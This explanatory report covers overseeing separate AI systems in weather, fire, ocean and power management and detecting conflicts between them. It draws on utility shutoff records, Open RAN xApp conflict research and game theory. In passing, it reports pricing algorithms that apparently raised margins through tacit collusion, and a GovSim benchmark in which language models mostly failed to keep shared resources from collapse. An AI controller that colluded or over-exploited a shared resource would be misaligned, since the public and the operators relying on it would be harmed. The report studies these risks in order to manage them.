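# Overseeing separate AI systems in weather, fire, ocean and power management, and resolving conflicts between their goals

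## What AI systems do in weather, fire, ocean and power management

Operators of critical infrastructure, the facilities and networks that a society cannot do without for long, now give part of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). This infrastructure includes power grids, water supply, flood defences and the emergency services that protect them. A weather service may use one AI system to forecast wind, while a fire agency uses another to spot smoke and a grid company uses a third to charge batteries. Different people buy these systems for different purposes, but the same physical conditions affect them all. A single gale can fan a fire, push the sea against a barrier and bring down power lines. Whoever oversees these systems has to know what each one does, how far it acts without a person, and where its actions change conditions for the others.

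Most automatic equipment runs in a loop of measuring, deciding and acting. A sensor measures a quantity, a controller compares the reading with a target (the set point) and computes a response, and a valve, switch or motor carries it out. For example, the controller for a hillside water tank starts a pump when the level falls below the set point and stops it when the tank is full. If the pump loses electricity, the sensor can keep reporting a falling level, but the controller has no way to refill the tank.

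An AI adviser only informs or recommends. Examples include forecast models, programs that look for smoke in camera images and language-model assistants in control rooms. An AI controller changes physical equipment, either directly or after a person approves the change. The same kind of software can serve in either role. In 2016 Google used a learned system to recommend cooling settings to its data centre staff, and by 2018 a later version was setting the cooling directly, with staff able to take back control.

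Equipment can also act on its own without AI. A fixed-rule system follows thresholds and procedures that engineers wrote, so anyone with access can read the rule behind an action. A learned system's behaviour comes from data, so its operator has to test it to find out how it behaves in conditions the data did not cover.

### Weather forecasting and cloud seeding

Learned models have advanced furthest in forecasting. For decades the main forecasts came from numerical weather prediction, in which supercomputers solve physical equations for the atmosphere. A learned model predicts the weather from patterns in past data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies national weather services, has issued forecasts from its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), since 2025. It put a second version into service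 on 12 May 2026, the same day as an upgrade to its physics-based model (ECMWF, 2026). By ECMWF's own assessment, the learned model's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables in the medium range (*2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, 2026).

AI weather models are also fast. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs a global one called AIGFS. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that AIGFS produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, with 0.3% of the computing that the older physics-based system needs. The 0.3% excludes the energy used for training. NOAA still runs the older system, partly because AIGFS was trained on its data. FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* describes another model that combines the two approaches.

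All of these systems are advisory. In 2026, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center added a Google DeepMind model to some of the blended forecasts they consult on a storm's track and strength. The centre's operations chief told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so the specialists still choose among them (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's Met Office is more cautious. It is testing Google's WeatherNext 3 in experimental settings, while physics-based models still underpin its forecasts and severe weather warnings, according to its *Exploring future forecasting*.

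The Guardian's *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in *Science Advances* which found that learned models underperform on record-breaking extremes because they tend to predict weather that resembles the past. Physics-based models do not share that weakness. An average error score, such as ECMWF's 5 to 15%, is therefore less useful to dam managers and power companies than it seems, because their hardest decisions involve unprecedented storms.

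Forecasting does not change the weather. The closest thing to weather control is cloud seeding, in which aircraft or drones release silver iodide to make liquid in a cold cloud freeze and fall as snow. Seeding needs a suitable existing cloud, and silver iodide works only at about −5 °C or colder (Infobae, *Drones que hacen llover*, 2026). Rainmaker (2026), a US company that seeds with drones, claims its 2026 operations in Oregon and Utah added over 143 million gallons of water, roughly what 1,750 American households use in a year. A single reservoir in the Pacific Palisades district of Los Angeles holds 117 million gallons.

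Scientists quoted by Infobae want peer review before they accept the company's result. A later trial shows the same limits. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) estimates that August flights over Alaska's Kenai Peninsula produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of extra precipitation over three hours, from clouds that were already precipitating. Seeding may become a useful supplement to winter snow, but it can't turn away a windstorm or end a fire season.

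### Fire detection, power shutoffs and suppression

In fire management, AI systems also mostly monitor. ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than a thousand cameras run from the University of California San Diego, has used AI since 2023 to look for smoke in its images. Alerts go to a dispatch centre, where staff check the image before sending crews. Drones that put out fires by themselves are still in trials. In XPRIZE Wildfire, a competition that opened in 2023, teams must find and extinguish a fire anywhere in a 1,000-square-kilometre area within ten minutes, without human control, while leaving decoy fires alone.

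Power companies also have to prevent fires from starting, because wind can throw branches onto live lines or break the lines. Californian utilities therefore switch off parts of their network in dangerous weather, a measure called a Public Safety Power Shutoff. The state regulator requires a report after each shutoff. Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for November 4, 2024 De-Energization Event* (2024) describes the procedure in some detail.

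Edison sets thresholds for sustained wind, gusts and its Fire Potential Index on each circuit, a section of its local network. The index runs from 1 to 17 and combines wind with the dryness of the air and vegetation. Edison generally cuts power to a circuit when the index and either wind speed reach their thresholds. On the Acosta circuit in San Bernardino County, the thresholds were 38 mph for sustained wind, 55 mph for gusts and 13 for the index. When Edison decided to cut power there, sustained wind was only 29 mph, but gusts had reached 56 mph and the index had reached 13.09.

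Edison uses the thresholds to recommend shutoffs, but human incident commanders make each decision. Edison may lower a wind threshold when conditions look worse than expected or when many circuits need attention at once. It cut power to the Anton circuit in Ventura County with gusts at 54.4 mph, slightly below the listed threshold of 55. The recommendations follow fixed rules, though some inputs come from machine learning models that estimate how likely equipment is to fail.

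### Sea barriers and reservoirs

The clearest case of a machine that acts alone, though it is not AI, is the Maeslant barrier, a pair of floating gates that can close the waterway between Rotterdam and the North Sea. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, published by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the gates close automatically when the predicted water level exceeds 3 metres above the national reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht. Nobody has to approve the closure, although an operational team watches and can take over by hand.

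Inside the barrier, one computer system (BOS) issues a command and another (BES) operates the machinery and reports back. BOS then sends the next command, and this repeats until the barrier is shut. Because people wrote BOS's rules, engineers could check it with formal methods, which compare a mathematical model of a program with its stated requirements. No comparable check is available for a learned forecast model as large as AIFS. The two kinds of system can still be connected, because the barrier's operation depends on a prediction. If a learned model produced part of that prediction, an AI system used for advice would in effect help control the gates.

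A person is usually involved in deciding how much water a reservoir releases. At Lake Mendocino in northern California, managers set the releases, using forecasts of heavy winter rain to judge whether to hold water for the dry season or release it to make room for a flood.

### The power grid

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from one second to the next. Automatic generation control, which adjusts the set points of power stations every few seconds, has done much of this balancing for decades with fixed formulas. Optimisation programs work out the cheapest combination of plants to run over the coming minutes and hours while keeping the network safe. Learned models mostly supply these programs with forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine rather than controlling plants directly.

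Tesla's Autobidder forecasts prices, bids into the electricity market and dispatches large batteries, including the Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia, without a person approving each action. This makes it fully an AI controller, though its action space (the set of actions it is able and permitted to take) is narrow. In demand control, customers allow software to shift a thermostat's set point or delay charging a car at peak hours.

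| Domain | System | Basis of its output | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | AIFS | Learned | Forecasters, on its advice |
| Fire | ALERTCalifornia | Learned | Dispatchers, after checking the image |
| Fire and power | Edison's safety shutoffs | Fixed thresholds, some learned inputs | Incident commander approves |
| Ocean | Maeslant barrier | Fixed rules | The barrier, with staff on watch |
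| Power | Autobidder | Learned forecasts and optimisation | The software, within set limits |

Among these examples, only Autobidder both learns from data and acts on its own. No authority is yet known to run separate AI controllers in all four domains. But several of the couplings (the paths by which one system's action changes conditions for another) already exist, and they work the same way whether the command comes from a learned model, a written rule or an engineer.

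### Four kinds of dependency

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) set out a widely used vocabulary for these couplings in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. They call a link a dependency when one infrastructure relies on another, and an interdependency when each relies on the other. They classify the links as physical, cyber, geographic or logical.

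One system physically depends on another when it needs the other's material output. An electric pump needs power from the grid and a hydroelectric station needs water from a reservoir, so water and power systems can depend on each other.

In a cyber dependency, one system relies on information from another. The Maeslant barrier, for example, cannot close at the right moment without a water-level forecast. Such a dependency failed during Edison's November 2024 shutoff, when a fault at the company that runs its notification system kept nearly 11,600 messages from reaching customers who lost power.

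Two systems are geographically dependent when they are close enough for one local event to affect both, even if they exchange nothing. The Mountain fire, which broke out in Ventura County during that shutoff, destroyed a water company's pumping station and damaged parts of three Edison circuits.

A logical dependency is a link through some other mechanism, typically a policy, a market or a human decision. Edison's thresholds, for example, depend on the preparedness level that the regional centre for coordinating firefighting resources publishes each day. The level runs from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 meaning that crews and equipment are stretched. At those two levels, Edison keeps the threshold on its fire index at 12; otherwise, the threshold is 13 in most areas. A shortage of fire engines in one part of the region can therefore make a blackout more likely in another, through a link that wiring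 diagrams don't show.

### The shutoff that stopped a water pump

The Mountain fire also shows how two sensible safety measures can conflict when one physically depends on the other. Hydrants in hill districts draw on tanks above them, and electric pumps refill the tanks. When a utility cuts the power to prevent ignition, the refilling stops. DSRSD, a Californian water district, explains in *Emergency Generators to Move Water During Power Shutoffs* that without power at its critical pump stations, it cannot move water into reservoirs that firefighters may need.

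Edison reported that its shutoff in early November 2024 cut power to 71,044 customers on 106 circuits, including 1,776 critical facilities and pieces of infrastructure. Patrols afterwards found 11 instances of damage or hazard on the lines, such as broken wires, any of which might have sparked if the circuit had been live.

The fire started near Somis at about 9 a.m. on 6 November. *Firefighters faced low water pressure when battling California's Mountain fire*, by Toohey in the *Los Angeles Times*, reconstructs the water problems. A pump belonging to Crestview Mutual Water Company, which supplies 625 customers near Camarillo, lost power in the planned shutoff at 2 p.m. and didn't get a generator until 11 p.m. A neighbouring company, Pleasant Valley Mutual, lost one pumping station to the flames. Hydrants in the hills ran dry, in one case while a crew from Santa Barbara County was inside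 a burning house. The fire destroyed more than 240 structures, but nobody died.

It is unknown how much of that loss the missing nine hours of pumping caused. Fire chiefs told Toohey that crews expect hydrants to fail in a fire of this size and had found water elsewhere. An official at the local water wholesaler said the tanks can support daily use and one large building fire, with perhaps three or four engines, but hundreds came. The timing partly supports these accounts. Firefighters first reported low pressure about five hours after ignition, around the time the pump stopped, so heavy use had probably already begun to empty the system. Three months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Backup power and full water tanks should be required* (2025) still described the effect of the pump failures on the fire as unclear.

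A dry hydrant is not always evidence of a power shutoff. CalEPA's *Palisades Fire and Water Supply Analysis* (2025) records that crews in Los Angeles had stopped using hydrants by 9 January 2025, two days into that fire, but a water researcher told the Los Angeles Times that power shutoffs did not appear to have been an issue there. In the Ventura case, a shutoff did disable a pump while crews were fighting a fire, though the case does not establish how many houses the pump would have saved.

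To weigh a shutoff, Edison divides each circuit's wildfire score by its outage score, and a ratio above 1 favours cutting the power. The wildfire score comes from simulations of the acres, buildings and people that a fire would threaten. For the outage score, Edison assumes 24 hours without power, adds $250 in losses per customer and uses past blackouts to estimate deaths and injuries. It then raises that score on circuits with a high share of vulnerable customers or critical infrastructure. A water pump can count in the outage score as an affected customer, but the listed inputs include no separate term for the pump's effect on the fire.

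A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *p* be the chance that a live line starts a fire and *q* the chance that a fire starts in some other way. Let *L* be the expected damage of a fire when the pumps work, *D* the extra damage when they do not, and *H* the ordinary harm of the outage. If the pumps have no backup, cutting the power lowers the total expected loss only when

*p* × *L* > *H* + *q* × *D*

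The last term, *q* × *D*, is the coupling. It might well leave the decision unchanged for most circuits, since Edison's ratios are high, at 315 for Anton and 28 for the lowest of the five circuits printed in the body of its filing. But Edison lists no probability of ignition among the circuit-specific inputs, so the ratios need some care. They seem to compare the damage from a fire that has already started with the harm of an outage that is certain. In any case, under the inequality, a generator at the pump is a better remedy than leaving dangerous lines live. It brings *D* close to zero for this cause, so the community keeps its water as well as the lower risk of ignition.

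This remedy works only if somebody has the generator and knows when to start it. Edison kept ten mobile generators for critical facilities and sent out two during the event, both to community centres. It also failed to give 460 critical facilities the required warning two to three days ahead, and failed to give 64 the warning due in the last few hours. There is no record of whether Crestview was among them.

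Pumps have lost power during other fires too. LAist reports that a shutoff cut power to a pump during the Old Waterman Fire, and San Bernardino County crews had to look for another source. During the 2017 Thomas Fire, a fire captain told LAist that pumps had failed because the power infrastructure itself went down. A generator would have helped there too. Shutoffs are frequent. Southern California Edison counted 8 in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

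Some water agencies have arranged backup equipment on their own. EBMUD, which serves the eastern side of San Francisco Bay, stationed 40 portable generators and pumps at critical sites ahead of one fire season. In Ventura County, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 367* (2025) will require suppliers that serve high-risk zones to have 24 hours of backup power for critical pumps, or an equivalent outside supply of water, from July 2030. A generator can cost more than $500,000 before installation, a large expense for a company with 625 customers. The wholesaler's deputy general manager complained to the Los Angeles Times that water agencies were having to "pick up the liability that Edison is shedding".

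## Finding where two systems can conflict

Before a fire starts, an operator can look for links like the one between Edison's shutoff and the water pump. The operator lists what each system does, draws the links between the systems, and searches the drawing for places where two systems meet.

### The list and the graph

For each system, the list shows what it measures, which settings it can change, which outcomes those settings affect, how often it acts and who owns it. The table below gives these details for four systems in an invented river valley with a hydroelectric dam.

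| System | Measures | Settings it changes | Outcomes it affects | How often it acts | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Satellite, radar and station readings | None | None directly | Every six hours | Weather service |
| Fire-risk shutoff | Wind, humidity, dryness of vegetation | Switches on power lines | Fires started, homes without power, load on the remaining lines | A few times a year | Power company |
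| Reservoir | Lake level, inflow, river level below the dam | Flow through the turbines and spillway gates | Flooding, summer water supply | Daily | Water agency |
| Grid dispatch | Demand, station output, load on each line | Output of power stations, including the dam's turbines | Balance of supply and demand, load on the lines | Every five minutes | Grid operator |

Most of these entries come from manuals, contracts and the people who run the equipment. The outcome entries are the hardest to fill in, because a setting can affect things its owner has no reason to measure.

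A list of links needs updating mainly when someone adds or rewires equipment. An alternative is to start from scenarios, such as a windstorm in October, and ask what each system would do. In *Selected Grid Architecture Principles and Consequences*, a report for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, Taft (2019) argues against designing a power grid that way, because the set of scenarios is almost unbounded and keeps changing, so nobody can complete it or find their way around it. Taft uses a few large scenarios to check the finished design.

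The list can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every system, setting and outcome. Arrows run from each system to the settings it changes, from each setting to the outcomes it affects, and from each outcome back to any system that measures it. Researchers call this a conflict graph. Searching it means looking for a dot that two systems can both reach.

In a direct conflict, two controllers send incompatible commands for the same setting, which appears on the graph as a dot where both their arrows end. In the valley, the dispatch and reservoir programs both control the flow through the dam's turbines, and generating more electricity uses more water. On a cold evening, the dispatch program may command full output while the reservoir program commands a lower flow to save water for summer. The difference in timing makes this worse, since the dispatch program can change the flow 288 times between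 two daily reservoir decisions.

Two systems can conflict indirectly when they control different settings that affect the same outcome, such as the load on a power line. When the shutoff program opens the switches on one line, the power that line was carrying moves to the lines beside it. If dispatch has also raised the output of a station that feeds those lines, the two decisions together can overload them.

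An implicit conflict arises from a dependency that nobody has recorded. Suppose the river gauge below the dam draws its electricity from a circuit on the shutoff list. After a shutoff, the gauge stops reporting, and the reservoir program keeps using the last reading and releases water into a river that has since risen. A search of the graph can't find this conflict until somebody adds the missing arrow from the line switches to the gauge.

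The graph has no arrow from the forecast to any setting, so the forecast can't conflict directly with another system. But the other three systems all use the forecast, so the graph needs an arrow from it to each of them. A forecast that overstates both the wind and the rain could cause a needless shutoff and a needless release on the same afternoon.

### Where the three types come from

The three types come from research on mobile networks. A radio access network is the part of a mobile network, mainly the base stations, that connects phones by radio. An open radio access network (Open RAN) divides this equipment into parts with published interfaces, so an operator can combine products from several companies. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of vendors, operators, integrators and academic partners, writes the specifications.

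A controller in the network hosts small control programs called xApps, which work on a cycle of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. One vendor's xApp may spread users evenly across base stations while another's turns transmitters down to save electricity. Many xApps are AI controllers, because they run learned models and change the network without waiting for approval.

Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, ran two xApps on a wireless test network, one to maximise users' download speed and the other to save energy. Both controlled how many of the network's 50 resource blocks, its units of radio capacity, went to one group of users. Run separately, the first xApp gave a median speed of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy saver kept the allocation to about 5 blocks. Running both at once caused a direct conflict, and the allocation swung back and forth. Speed fell to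 about half of what the first xApp achieved alone, yet the network used more capacity than it did under the energy saver alone.

Telephone engineers called an older form of this problem feature interaction. A customer may have both call waiting and call forwarding. When a second call arrives during the first, the exchange can alert the customer or send the call to another number. Each feature works well alone, and the right choice depends on what the customer wants. Engineers have held workshops on such cases since 1992.

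The technical literature on conflicts in Open RAN is well developed, partly because an xApp has to register before it can change a setting or read a measurement, so part of the graph exists from the start. Researchers can also provoke conflicts in a simulator without disrupting phone service. Power companies and water agencies have no shared register of this kind, so their staff have to list the settings and measurements themselves.

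The number of possible conflicts grows quickly. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) puts the number of adjustable settings at more than 2,000 per cell, the area that one set of radio equipment covers. It estimates that 20 xApps sharing just five settings give about 10,000 combinations to check in every control cycle. Four infrastructure systems make only six pairs, which a few people can review in a meeting.

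It is less certain how much else carries over from phone networks to dams. Brach del Prever and colleagues argue that methods from supply chains and industrial control do not suit radio networks, because conditions there are harder to predict and change faster. That difference is also a reason for caution when applying methods from radio networks to dams. The definitions of conflict should transfer well because they need only systems, settings and outcomes, but detection rates from a radio simulator are weak evidence of how well the same methods would detect conflicts on a river.

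A shared dot also shows only that a conflict is possible. Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that their two xApps can behave alike when few people are using the network, since neither needs to claim much capacity. In the valley, too, the dispatch and reservoir programs will make the same choice about the turbines in a wet spring, when the lake is full and water must be released. The operator should therefore note beside each shared dot the conditions in which the two systems would make conflicting choices.

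### Different meanings of "implicit"

Researchers agree on what a direct conflict is but use "implicit" in several ways. Brach del Prever and colleagues, who restate the O-RAN Alliance's classes, distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts by whether anyone can observe the dependency.

*Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2024) defines an implicit conflict as a chain of effects that passes through another program's decisions. For example, one program (an xApp) changes how the network divides its capacity, which changes users' speeds. A second xApp monitors those speeds and responds by moving users between base stations.

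In *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat two xApps as conflicting only if one setting alters another. For example, when an xApp changes a cell's bandwidth, it also changes the number of resource blocks that a second xApp can allocate.

Two systems can conflict over a shared limit. In *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), each xApp keeps the total transmitter power within a budget when it runs alone, but together they can exceed it.

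Wadud and two colleagues call the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts "hard to understand". Their paper *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) offers a clearer test, in which a conflict is implicit if an observed effect is missing from the recorded links. The case of the silent river gauge is implicit by this test.

The definition of an implicit conflict affects what an operator can find by searching. An operator can draw a chain through another program's readings, a setting that alters another setting, or a limit that two systems share. The graph should therefore include arrows between settings and a note of every shared limit. The search will completely miss only dependencies that nobody recorded. Success rates for implicit conflicts are also not comparable between papers that define the term differently, because they may measure different things.

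### Faults in the chain of command

The conflict graph shows that two systems control the same equipment, but not how that came about. Taft helps explain this by naming three faults in how a grid's controls are arranged. A grid has tiers, with a regional operator running the high-voltage network, local operators running the distribution lines below it, and homes and their devices at the bottom.

A home battery that takes orders from both the local and regional operators can receive conflicting ones. Suppose that on a sunny afternoon, rooftop solar panels push the voltage on the street too high, so the local operator orders the battery to charge. At the same moment, the regional operator is short of power because a station has failed, so it orders the battery to discharge. Each order is reasonable given the information its sender has.

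The regional operator's order is a tier bypass, which Taft defines as a connection or command to something more than one tier away. It skips the local operator, who is responsible for the voltage on the street. In Taft's example, a regional operator also bypasses the local one, which creates a conflict over the reliability of the local network. On the conflict graph, the battery appears as an ordinary direct conflict, with two arrows ending at one setting. Operators who know that a bypass caused it can infer that they will probably have the same trouble with every other battery the regional operator can reach.

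Gapping is the opposite fault, in which a device operates with no connection to any higher tier. A battery that charges on its own timer is an example. One such battery has little effect, but if a whole town sets its timers to the same cheap hour, the local operator faces a surge in demand that it cannot foresee or postpone.

Hidden coupling occurs when the layout lets two controllers interfere with each other by accident. Taft uses "coupling" more narrowly than most writers on infrastructure, to mean a piece of equipment that more than one controller can control. In one of the report's examples, two controllers interfere with each other's control of the voltage on the low-voltage side of a circuit because the wires happen to connect them.

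In *DER Control Requires Co-Control*, Taft describes the same fault on a larger scale. One program dispatches power stations and storage, and a second limits the output of wind and solar plants. If nothing links the two, the first program treats changes in wind and solar output as outside disturbances, and its balancing of supply and demand becomes volatile too.

Software can also couple systems. Taft warns that power companies commonly run separate applications side by side, connected through shared back-end software, so a failure in one can degrade the others. The list should therefore include databases and communication links as well as valves and switches.

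An operator can look for these faults by adding the chain of command to the graph, with an arrow from each organisation to the systems it directs. A tier bypass then appears as an arrow that skips a level, and a gap appears as a device with no arrow from above. Hidden coupling is harder to see because it appears only if the graph also includes the wires, pipes and software that connect the equipment.

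### Inferring missing links from data

Records of past behaviour may reveal links that nobody knew existed. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into three stages. First, a program scores how strongly each setting and outcome are related. It then selects the scores that are high enough to count as links. Finally, it searches the resulting graph of links for the patterns that define each type of conflict.

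Zolghadr and colleagues built what they describe as the first method of this kind to learn unknown links from data. It uses a graph neural network, a model that updates its description of each point in a network by combining it with those of neighbouring points. Here each point was a moment in time, with the values of seven settings and four outcomes, and its neighbours were the moments just before and after. After training the model, the researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of quantities in its output. They treated correlations above 0.5 as links and added the links already known from the xApps' registrations.

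The data came from equations rather than a network. With *P* for a setting and *K* for an outcome, two of the four equations were:

*K*₁ = 0.5 × exp(−(*P*₁ + 50)² / (2*P*₂)²)

*K*₃ = exp(−(*P*₄ + *K*₁)² / (2*P*₅)²)

Changing *P*₁ also changes *K*₃, even though *P*₁ does not appear in the formula for *K*₃, because that formula includes *K*₁. The researchers drew the settings at random, calculated the outcomes and tested how much of the graph the model could rebuild from these numbers. With 450 samples and 600 training passes, it rebuilt the whole graph. Finding every indirect conflict took about as much training, because a single false link can create a false conflict. For implicit conflicts, 200 passes were enough.

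These perfect scores come from a small, tidy problem with four xApps. The researchers also chose the 0.5 cut-off by experiment, on data whose true links they knew. A water agency looking for unknown links has no such data to test a cut-off against, and a poor choice would either miss real links or include many false ones.

Santos and colleagues removed the need to choose a cut-off by using a mathematical rule that sets weak scores to exactly zero. They also replaced the graph neural network with two smaller networks, one for settings and one for outcomes. On 10,000 samples from the same four-xApp model, the new design needed a median of 25 training passes to rebuild the graph perfectly, compared with 49 for the older one. It needed 15 passes to find all the implicit conflicts, compared with 208. However, they trained the new design on the true list of links between settings and outcomes,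 so the experiment measures how fast a model learns known links and doesn't test whether it can discover them.

Wadud and colleagues worked at a larger scale, using simulated data for 5 to 50 xApps over a million time steps. Their best model, a graph neural network trained with extra artificial examples of the rare conflict types, classified more than 99.9% of cases correctly for every number of xApps tested. But the researchers had labelled the data using a rule they wrote, which already had the full table of recorded links. The score shows that the model can copy this rule, but not that it can find a link missing from the table.

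The same experiment also had weaker results. With 10 xApps and frequent conflicts, a plain graph neural network was right 95.7% of the time, but it scored only 69% on a measure that gives each type of case equal weight, however rare. At least 90% of the cases contained no conflict, so a program that always answered "no conflict" would have been right at least 90% of the time. An operator offered a conflict detector should ask how it scores on the rare types.

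The researchers also tried their models in a more realistic network simulator, with 117 users and 13 cells laid out as in central Dublin. This test covered only direct conflicts, which are the easiest to find from a list. The learned models took about 0.12 milliseconds to classify a case, and the written rule took 0.41 milliseconds. Both times are far shorter than the fastest xApp cycle, which is 10 milliseconds, and the difference doesn't matter for a reservoir program that acts once a day.

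Correlation can also mislead when two events share a cause. In winter, storms bring down power lines and fill reservoirs, so power failures and large water releases would rise together in the valley's records even if neither affected the other. Causal inference is meant to avoid this error by estimating what would happen if somebody changed one setting and left everything else alone. This usually involves comparing cases in which the other known influences are similar.

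Sharma and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated network with one base station and one user. They ran 1,000 episodes with random values for transmitter power, bandwidth, the number of resource blocks and the number of antennas. They trained a model to predict three outcomes from these settings, measured how much each setting contributed to the predictions and drew arrows from the most influential settings. Then they estimated the size of each effect.

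Power and bandwidth both affected spectral efficiency, the amount of data the network carries for the bandwidth it uses. Raising the power by 1 dBm increased efficiency by 0.00251 on average, while adding 1 megahertz of bandwidth reduced it by 0.00320. An xApp that controls power and another that controls bandwidth would therefore conflict indirectly. Knowing the size of each effect lets an operator ignore links that are real but tiny.

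The method also largely missed the effects that engineers would expect bandwidth and resource blocks to have on the user's speed. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to transmitter power, whose effect was so large in their simulation that it masked the others. Their statistical checks, which included replacing a setting with random numbers, did not correct the omission because they tested only the arrows already on the graph. The experiment was also easier than real life because the researchers drew the settings largely at random and ran no actual xApps. Working controllers choose their settings in response to conditions, which makes cause and effect much harder to separate.

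Even with all its arrows, a graph doesn't show an operator when a conflict will break out. Fang and colleagues address this with ZODIAC, a method that doesn't require running the xApps together to collect data. It learns to imitate each xApp and the network from records in which only one xApp was active. A generative model then proposes plausible sequences of events. ZODIAC steers it towards sequences in which the xApps would clash, and away from situations where the imitations are unreliable, because their errors could look like conflicts.

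The researchers replayed the 20 situations that ZODIAC ranked highest in a simulator with the real xApps running together. In a network of three base stations and five users, 78% of the situations produced an implicit conflict, compared with 71% for the best competing search method and 7.5% for random search. In a more detailed simulator, where the researchers tested for direct conflicts, the figures were 75%, 68.5% and 5.5%. They claim in the abstract an improvement of more than 20% at this task, but their main results show a lead of only 5 to 7 percentage points over the best alternative.

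ZODIAC's gain over random search is large, and it would be valuable to anyone who can't safely test two systems by running them together. But someone has to define what counts as a conflict before the search starts. In the implicit case, the researchers supplied the power budget. In the valley, ZODIAC could identify the weather most likely to make two systems break a known limit on the river's level, but it couldn't reveal that the river gauge depends on the power line.

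Infrastructure operators also have much less data for some of their systems. Zolghadr and colleagues needed 450 samples even in a simulation without noise, but Edison had only 42 shutoffs from 2023 to 2025, each in different weather. A dispatch program that acts every five minutes produces 42 records in a few hours, so learned methods could suggest links for its engineers to check. For shutoffs, the operator will learn more by asking an electrician which circuit feeds the gauge.

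## Why good local decisions can make the whole worse

A shared dot on the conflict graph shows where two systems meet, but not why they can cause harm there when both work as designed. Their controllers may have different goals, or they may share a goal but act on different information. Even with the same goal and information, their corrections may add up to more than the equipment needs. An operator needs to know which of these is the cause, because a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

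*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures between AI systems by the systems' goals. Miscoordination occurs when systems with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when systems have different but partly overlapping goals and reach an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for any other. The direct, indirect and implicit conflicts on the graph concern commands and settings instead, so two controllers with the same goal can conflict in that sense by sending incompatible commands to one valve.

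The remaining type, collusion, is unwanted cooperation. After German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. Programs that bid batteries into an electricity market could in principle learn to collude too, so more cooperation is not always better.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, but not conflict, to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict may get worse as the systems become more capable.

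### A supply that several controllers share

Suppose two controllers draw water from one supply, one for a city and one for farms. Each unit drawn is worth 12 minus the total draw, because heavier use lowers the pressure for everyone. A controller's gain is the number of units it draws multiplied by the value of a unit. If the other controllers together draw *o*, a controller that draws *x* gains

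*x* × (12 − *o* − *x*)

This is zero when *x* is 0 or 12 − *o*, and it peaks halfway between, so the best draw is (12 − *o*)/2. If one controller draws 4, the other's best draw is (12 − 4)/2 = 4. When both draw 4, then, neither can improve its own result by changing its draw alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The total draw is 8, each unit is worth 4, and each controller gains 16, for a total of 32.

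A joint draw of 6 would be better. Each unit would be worth 6, for a total gain of 36, or 18 per controller. But if both draw 3 and the farm controller then maximises its own gain, it raises its draw to 4.5. Its gain rises to 20.25, the city's falls to 13.5, and the total drops to 33.75. The city controller then adjusts its draw in response, and successive adjustments bring both draws to 4. This is a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because both controllers would gain more if each drew 3.

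The price of anarchy measures the loss. It is the best achievable total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, here 36/32, or 1.125. For *n* identical controllers, each one's best draw satisfies

*x* = (12 − (*n* − 1)*x*)/2, so *x* = 12/(*n* + 1)

The total draw is then 12*n*/(*n* + 1), and each unit is worth 12/(*n* + 1). Multiplying the two gives a total gain of 144*n*/(*n* + 1)². The best total is still 36, however many controllers share it, so

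price of anarchy = 36 ÷ [144*n*/(*n* + 1)²] = (*n* + 1)²/(4*n*)

| Controllers | Draw of each | Total draw | Total gain | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 23.04 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 3.03 |

As the number of controllers grows, the total draw approaches 12, at which point water has no value. Economists know this game from Cournot's 1838 model of competing firms. *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* also identifies it with the tragedy of the commons, in which users nearly exhaust a shared resource.

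Each controller in the example calculates its best draw exactly, so replacing it with a more capable AI controller that had the same goal would change nothing. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark called GovSim, which put 15 language models in charge of imaginary fisheries, pastures and pollution limits. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old and none ran a real water supply, so the percentage is weak evidence about a reservoir program. But it is a reason not to assume that an AI system will limit its use of a shared resource just because it can describe the problem.

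### How large the loss can be

*Worst-case Equilibria*, which introduced this measure, examined how much performance the internet loses because no authority directs its users. It separated losses due to a lack of coordination from those due to a lack of information. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) invert the ratio for benefits, which would give the two-controller supply a value of 0.89. They call selfish behaviour "benign" when the ratio is close to 1, since central control would then gain little.

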